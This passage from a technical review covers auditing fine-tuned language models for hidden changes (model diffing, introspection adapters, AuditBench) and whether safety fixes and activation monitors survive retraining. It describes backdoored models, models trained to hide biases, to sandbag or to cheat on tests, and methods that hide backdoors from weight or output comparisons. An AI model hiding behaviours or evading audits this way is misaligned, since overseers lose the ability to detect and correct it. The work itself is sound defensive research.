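The hardest test used a model with 52 biases, based on false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training. Its developers had trained it to conceal these biases. One pass over ordinary web text found tokens related to at least a third of them. For instance, "chocolate" matched a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, so it helps to audit with several kinds of text.

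Kocher and colleagues already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to it. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate" among digits and prepositions and still have to discover the rule about recipes. Some matches are also loose, such as "math" for a claim that answers should reassure users that mathematics is difficult. When developers mixed web text into training, pornographic words often rose too, which could mislead an auditor.

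Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better grades for the agent, with or without web text mixed into the training. This comparison used only Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the baking facts, and it used the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

Still, Diff Mining plausibly has the advantage because ADL averages activations before translating them into words, which dilutes a change that appears in only some contexts. Diff Mining lists tokens in each context before counting them. "Chocolate" was in the top 100 at only one position in eight, but that was enough to rank it eighth overall.

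Output differences can also recover whole statements. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) starts a reply with a vague opening and amplifies the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' scores at every step of generation. It recovers exact names and numbers from models trained on false facts, without access to the weights.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran activation, output and weight comparisons on the same five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They turned every result into ranked lists of words and checked how high a word naming the backdoor's behaviour ranked. One backdoor came from context distillation. The teacher had a hidden prompt to mention whales in its answers, and the student learned to mention them only when a trigger was present.

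Their best weight method takes the strongest output directions of the weight change and estimates how later layers would transform them before translating them into words. It placed a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any method on the unmodified backdoors. The researchers then tried to hide the backdoors:

| Attempt to hide the backdoor | Output and activation comparisons | Weight comparison |
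|---|---|---|
| Penalise departures from the base model on prompts without the trigger | Target falls far down the lists | Best method mostly unaffected |
| Reorder the MLP blocks' hidden units | Still work | Fails |
| Train only the matrices that read from the residual stream | Still work | Fails |

Reordering a model's hidden units, along with the matching rows and columns of its weight matrices, doesn't change the model's function. But subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares columns that belong to different units, which hides the real change. No single method worked in all three attempts, so an auditor with access to the weights should compare both weights and outputs.

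For the backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, words associated with refusal ranked high on the list, but they also appeared for its control model, so their presence alone doesn't show that the method detected the backdoor. Scoring the lists required knowing the target word, so the scores measure how informative the lists are, not how often an auditor would succeed.

### Training an adapter to describe the change

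A list of words leaves the interpretation to the auditor. With Diff Interpretation Tuning, the fine-tuned model describes its own change in a sentence. Goel and colleagues first fine-tune many copies of a base model M, giving each copy Mᵢ a known behaviour with description yᵢ. They then train a single LoRA, A, so that every copy with A attached answers a question q with its own description. The loss is the average of

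−log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ with A)

over all the copies. If A learns a general way of reporting changes, it should also work on a fine-tuned model it has never seen.

In the main test, each copy was trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 when the researchers simply asked the model what topic it had been trained on. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code. Another adapter, trained on models that had learned news stories, scored 4.22 for summarising the stories' shared headline.

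Neither adapter worked on the other task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics. An adapter trained to report the secret codes got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise a code without being able to produce it, much as a computer can check a password without storing it in readable form.

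Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, improved generalization with a larger model, more varied behaviours, and a further training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. They applied one adapter to nine versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's training included no ciphers, but its reports led to a correct description of the harmful compliance in 57.8% of runs. On the model with 52 hidden biases, the reports described 16 of them, compared with 2 without the adapter. Diff Mining found a similar number, but its output was related words, which are less useful than explicit statements. The reports never included the model's underlying aim of scoring well with reward models.

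The main weakness is false alarms. A model that lacks the behaviours used to train the adapter still tends to report some of them. On two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% of responses with the adapter described hiding abilities, but so did 15.8% of responses from models without that behaviour. Auditors therefore have to treat a report as a hypothesis and test it.

Another method classifies a LoRA from its weights without running the model. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts each LoRA to a standard form, so that different factorizations of the same update look alike, and trains a classifier on many labelled examples. The classifier's predictions of test accuracy on science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the real scores. It was much worse at identifying which emotions a language LoRA's training data contained, with an average F1 score of 5.7% across the categories.

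### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for auditing tools. It uses versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, promoting itself or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from documents that described it. Each model was then trained in one of two ways not to confess. Combining these choices gives 56 models.

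An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess is right. The agent can always chat with the model and usually has one extra tool.

| Tool | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Helper model writes openings of raw text for the audited model to continue | 58.0 |
| Helper model sets up chats in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
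| Helper model writes the first words of replies | 51.6 |
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The improvement comes from the helper model trying many inputs at once. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the tool had these models write users' messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the models treated such users, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model.

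Tools that read or change activations helped only on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and been given the stronger training, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for them.

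None of AuditBench's tools uses the base model, so its results don't show that comparing models is ineffective. Shenoy and colleagues later tested their adapter on AuditBench and reached 59%. They give 53% as the next-best result, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

The benchmark also shows that finding evidence and using it are separate problems. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue raw text, the agent never did so. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool correctly identified features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Because accurate clues may not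 improve an audit, the tests of ADL and Diff Mining that gave the tools' results to an agent are more informative than those that only counted relevant words.

### What a distilled prompt or an exact edit should leave behind

These studies did not test exact edits or the full-distribution context distillation described earlier, so the expectations below are inferences from their results and the algebra.

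A distilled prompt that affects every answer, such as the brevity instruction, should shift the activations similarly each time. Averaging should detect that shift, but perhaps not at the start of a web page, because the student learned the behaviour in chat. The auditor should therefore also average over the openings of replies to ordinary requests. A prompt that applies only to some requests should leave a weaker trace, since the other training queries would hide it, as the web text hid the false facts. On-policy distillation may leave even less trace of the queries' subject matter, because the loss is zero wherever student and teacher already agree.

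The auditor can test a guess about the prompt. For example, if they suspect it was an instruction to be brief, they can run the base model with that instruction and the fine-tuned model without it on the same new requests. If the guess is right, the KL divergence between the two models' output distributions should be much lower than when the base model has no instruction. Differently worded prompts could pass equally well, so the test can support a guess about the prompt's effect but can't recover its exact wording.

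A steering vector written into a bias should be the easiest change to find, because for every token the activation difference is zero before the edited layer and exactly αv immediately after it. Comparing the two models' weights would also reveal the changed bias. However, ADL examines only the middle layer, so it would miss an edit made in a later layer.

Averaging activation differences across tokens can miss an edit that scales activations along a direction, because the change it makes varies in sign from token to token. The edit is much easier to detect in the weights. Apart from rounding, the difference between each edited matrix and the original has rank one, and when the edit uses one shared direction, all the differences share it. In the earlier toy model, W′ − W has the columns (−0.9, −1.2) and (−0.24, −0.32), which are −1.5 and −0.4 times the brevity direction (0.6, 0.8). An auditor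 can also recover the strength, −0.5, by dividing these multiples by the original columns' components along that direction, 3 and 0.8.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce that pattern in dozens of matrices. Reordering the hidden units would hide it in the MLP matrices until the auditor matched the columns again. The weights show only the direction and the strength, so to learn that the direction represents brevity, the auditor still has to translate it into words or steer the model with it.

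## Whether a safety fix survives further training

An audit's findings hold only until someone trains the model again. Developers and people who download open-weight models do this to adapt models to new tasks. Glass and colleagues tested whether steering edits last through such training. They wrote the edits into the weights of five models, trained each model further in two ordinary ways, and then measured its behaviour and weights.

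### A brevity edit after ordinary fine-tuning

The supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. The reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps and used a reward model to score the replies. Both kinds of training could change every weight.

For the brevity edit, the researchers define a preservation score from the average answer length L:

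P = (L original − L retrained) / (L original − L edited)

A score of 1 means that the whole effect remains, and 0 means that answers are as long as they were before the edit. In Qwen3-14B, the edit shortened the average answer from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and supervised fine-tuning lengthened it again to 26.8, so

P = (30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 0.29

| Model | Original length | Edited | After supervised | P, supervised | After reinforcement | P, reinforcement |
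|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 0.73 | 59.4 | 1.03 |

None of the five models scored close to the supervised mean of 0.73. The Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen lost most of it and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen's answers were short to begin with, so an increase of only about 10 tokens lowered its score sharply.

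Reinforcement learning preserved the effect in every model, but it used a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps. It also shortened unedited models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. Edited models' answers were 47.1 tokens shorter than unedited models' before this training and 36.5 tokens shorter when both had received it. About 77% of the effect therefore remained, compared with 103% if the baseline is unedited models before the training. Glass and colleagues don't report the same comparison for supervised fine-tuning, so the Llama scores above 1 may partly reflect short answers in OpenOrca.

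In the study's other condition, an edit that reduced refusals lost 69% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under reinforcement learning.

### Intact weights and lost behaviour

The obvious explanation for a lost effect is that training reversed the edit. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly each edited matrix writes along the steering direction d, which is the length of dᵀW. The weight-recovery ratio is

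ρ = (‖dᵀW retrained‖ − ‖dᵀW edited‖) / (‖dᵀW original‖ − ‖dᵀW edited‖)

If an edit raises this length from 10 to 15 and later training lowers it to 14.9, training has reversed 0.1 of the 5 added, so ρ = −0.1/−5 = 0.02. Over all 20 training runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02. For the brevity edit under supervised fine-tuning, ρ was at most 0.001, even though SOLAR's answers had returned to their original length.

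Lengths can hide a change of direction, so Glass and colleagues also calculated the share of the edit that later training cancelled:

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

E is the edit, U is the change from later training, and ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose the edit adds (3, 0) to a pair of weights and training adds (−0.03, 2). Then ⟨U, E⟩ is −0.09 and the edit's squared length is 9, so training has cancelled 1% of the edit, even though it changed the second weight a lot. In the real runs, training never cancelled more than 0.79% of the edit.

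An auditor who finds the edit still in the weights therefore can't conclude that the model still behaves as the edit intended. Glass and colleagues suggest that training works around the edit through other parts of the network, but they did not trace those parts. The low figures also arise because training changed what the matrices write along d by so little, an average of 1.35% of its original size in the supervised brevity runs. Even an update of that size that directly opposed the edit could have cancelled little of it, so quite small weight changes must be enough to bring a behaviour back.

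The study did not test the case that matters most for a safety fix, in which a developer adds a safety behaviour and later training removes it.

### Distilled safety after training on mathematics

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, directly tested whether a safety fix survives further training. Their teacher model, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safety during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Its developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and moral lessons. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. During distillation, it also trained on instruction-following and safety conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on one pass through GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

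The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across four benchmarks and the average accuracy on four tests of general ability. "Post-training" here means training on safety and instruction examples after pretraining.

| Source of the model's safety | Before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining and post-training | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
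| Post-training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| On-policy distillation, post-trained teacher | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| Off-policy distillation, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| On-policy distillation, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Before the mathematics training, the two students of the safety-pretrained teacher looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, one complied with harmful requests three times as often as the other. A safety test run straight after a conversion is therefore weak evidence of how long the safety will last. The on-policy student trained with reverse KL and the off-policy student with forward KL, so either the data source or the loss could explain the result.

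On-policy training wasn't enough by itself, since the student of the post-trained teacher ended up no safer than a model with post-training alone. This matters for distilled safety prompts and for SafeSteer, where the teacher is the student's own starting model with a prompt or vector added. Shang and colleagues did not test such teachers. Until someone does, a developer should expect the safety they produce to be about as fragile as that from ordinary post-training.

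Distillation's advantage shrank in larger students from another model family. After the mathematics training, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 11.9% of the time with distillation and 16.7% with post-training alone. The advantage also shrank when the researchers replaced some of the mathematics with harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, the 1.7-billion-parameter student did slightly better than the post-trained model (51.0% against 57.4% on a different test), and with 20% or more there was no clear difference.

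### How little training it takes

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two models to refuse harmful requests, using 256 or about 10,000 example refusals. Both models then gave no harmful answers on the HEx-PHI benchmark. The researchers next fine-tuned them on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that received a harmful answer.

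| Model | Refusals added | Before Alpaca | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

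Adding refusals worked perfectly when the researchers first tested it, but after Alpaca training, the model with added refusals was less safe than the same model without them in 8 of the 12 comparisons.

Full fine-tuning was harsh here, with five passes over the data at five times the learning rate Glass and colleagues used. It lowered the score of the Llama model with 256 added refusals by 14 points on the knowledge test MMLU, so some of the model's lost safety may reflect general damage. But the corresponding Qwen model lost only 3 points and still gave harmful answers to 72.4% of the requests. Choosing Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training didn't prevent the collapse in safety either.

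Gentler training can leave safety largely intact. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on science, mathematics and reading tasks. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two epochs and then declined. By the last epoch, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training.

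### Restoring safety and making it last

Lost refusals are often easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought harmful answers back to zero with 10 safety examples after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" required no further training and reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 added refusals. The retrained model therefore probably still detects harmful requests but no longer begins its reply with a refusal.

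Guo and colleagues also conclude that the failure is in the last layer, because copying that layer's activation from the safe model restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. But the last activation almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore the preference even if the damage were in an earlier layer. They report the recovered models' scores on knowledge and reading tests, which would not detect whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

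Mixing safety examples into the new training can prevent much of the loss. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained several 3-billion-parameter models on 60,000 chemistry samples. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed near 2% in every model.

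Some of these models had learned the desired values from the start of pretraining, through short moral reflections inserted into documents. Unlike SafeLM's pretraining, this did not clearly protect their refusals, but they still made better choices in moral dilemmas than the other models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that models pretrained on positive discussion of AI stayed more aligned than others after identical post-training.

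Reinforcement learning late in training may also make good behaviour last longer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used 5% of a training run to reward traits such as honesty and caution across many subjects. When they later trained the model to give bad medical advice, its alignment scores fell less than those of a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. They have not yet isolated the cause.

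### Whether an external vector still works

Further training can't erase a steering vector stored outside the weights, but it can change how the model responds to it. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy from successive versions of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from the first 0.22% of pretraining still steered the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity with those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Vectors extracted later had stronger effects. The post-training stage that teaches the model to prefer some answers over others made it respond less to the evil and sycophancy vectors, so a steering strength chosen before that stage would have been too low after it.

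The researchers also rescaled each vector to suit the model they were steering:

h′ = h + cμ(v/‖v‖)

Here μ is the average length of that model's own activations, so c keeps roughly the same meaning when training changes their length.

In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar report that steering along a cognitive-bias direction worked in a chat model but not in a related reasoning model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, changing the steering strength from +5 to −5 raised the share of answers that fell for the bias from 31% to 69%. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the share varied by at most 5 points and followed no steady pattern, although a simple classifier could still distinguish biased from unbiased cases using the model's activations. Liu and Sreedhar did not adjust the strength for the second model and don't rule out that a calibrated vector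 would work. The two models were also trained separately from the same base model, so this is a harder test than ordinary retraining of the chat model.

Results for vectors trained for mathematics fall between these. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues moved vectors between related models. Vectors from chat or mathematics versions gave base models 28% to 74% of the gain from the base models' own vectors.

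A runtime fix may also depend on a probe, a small classifier that reads activations and decides when to steer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found that the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated 17 to 35 degrees during distillation and chat training. But the old probes still worked about as well on XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

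*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports more failures. Probes became substantially worse in 43% of cases after LoRA training, but in only about 2% after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The two studies agree better than these figures suggest, because Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable, with substantial losses in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for probes for private information. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) still found that training a LoRA on 256 refusal examples lowered the performance of XSTest probes by 8.1 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Duan selected 111 degraded probes for repair and repaired all of them by realigning activations, without new labelled data.

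### Choosing between a runtime fix and a weight fix

An operator who runs the model should usually keep the fix at runtime, as a prompt or a vector. Glass and colleagues recommend this for vectors when the software can apply them, because the operator can recompute a vector after each training run. They suspect that a behaviour restored by retraining may no longer depend on the original direction, in which case the old vector would not control it. They did not test this, so the operator has to check that the vector still works.

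A developer who releases a model's weights has to build the safety fix into them. Releasing the test prompts and some safety examples with the model would let users check whether the fix still works after further training and mix the examples into their own training data.

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can include safety examples in every training run and also apply a prompt or vector afterwards. If the weights already contain a distilled version of the prompt, the company should test the model with and without the prompt, because adding it back can lower accuracy.

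### Rechecking after each training run

1. Before release, fine-tune a copy of the fixed model on 100 harmless examples and another on several thousand, then repeat the safety tests. This reveals fragility that a test of the fixed model alone would miss.
2. Save the fixed model's results on harmful requests, on harmless requests that resemble them, and on its main task. Keep the prompts, judge and sampling settings the same for later tests.
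3. Include safety examples in any new training, starting at about 5% of the data, and use LoRA if it is accurate enough for the task.
4. Test the exact version that will go into use, read some of its replies and use more than one judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, which an automated judge often marked as unsafe.
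5. If possible, give the unfixed model the same new training as a control. Suppose a fix lowers harmful answers from 20% to 2%, and after retraining the rates are 24% without the fix and 8% with it. The preservation score is (20 − 8)/(20 − 2) = 0.67. Compared with the control, the fix keeps (24 − 8)/(20 − 2) = 0.89 of its effect. The decision to deploy should still depend on whether 8% is acceptable.
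6. For a runtime vector, measure the new model's activation length, search again for the best strength, and compare the old vector with a recomputed one. Retest any probe that decides when to apply it.
7. If safety has fallen, train on a few dozen safety examples and repeat every test, including the one for harmless requests. Then repeat the trial fine-tuning from step 1 on the repaired model. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that a model can behave well again after such a repair and still relapse quickly under further training.
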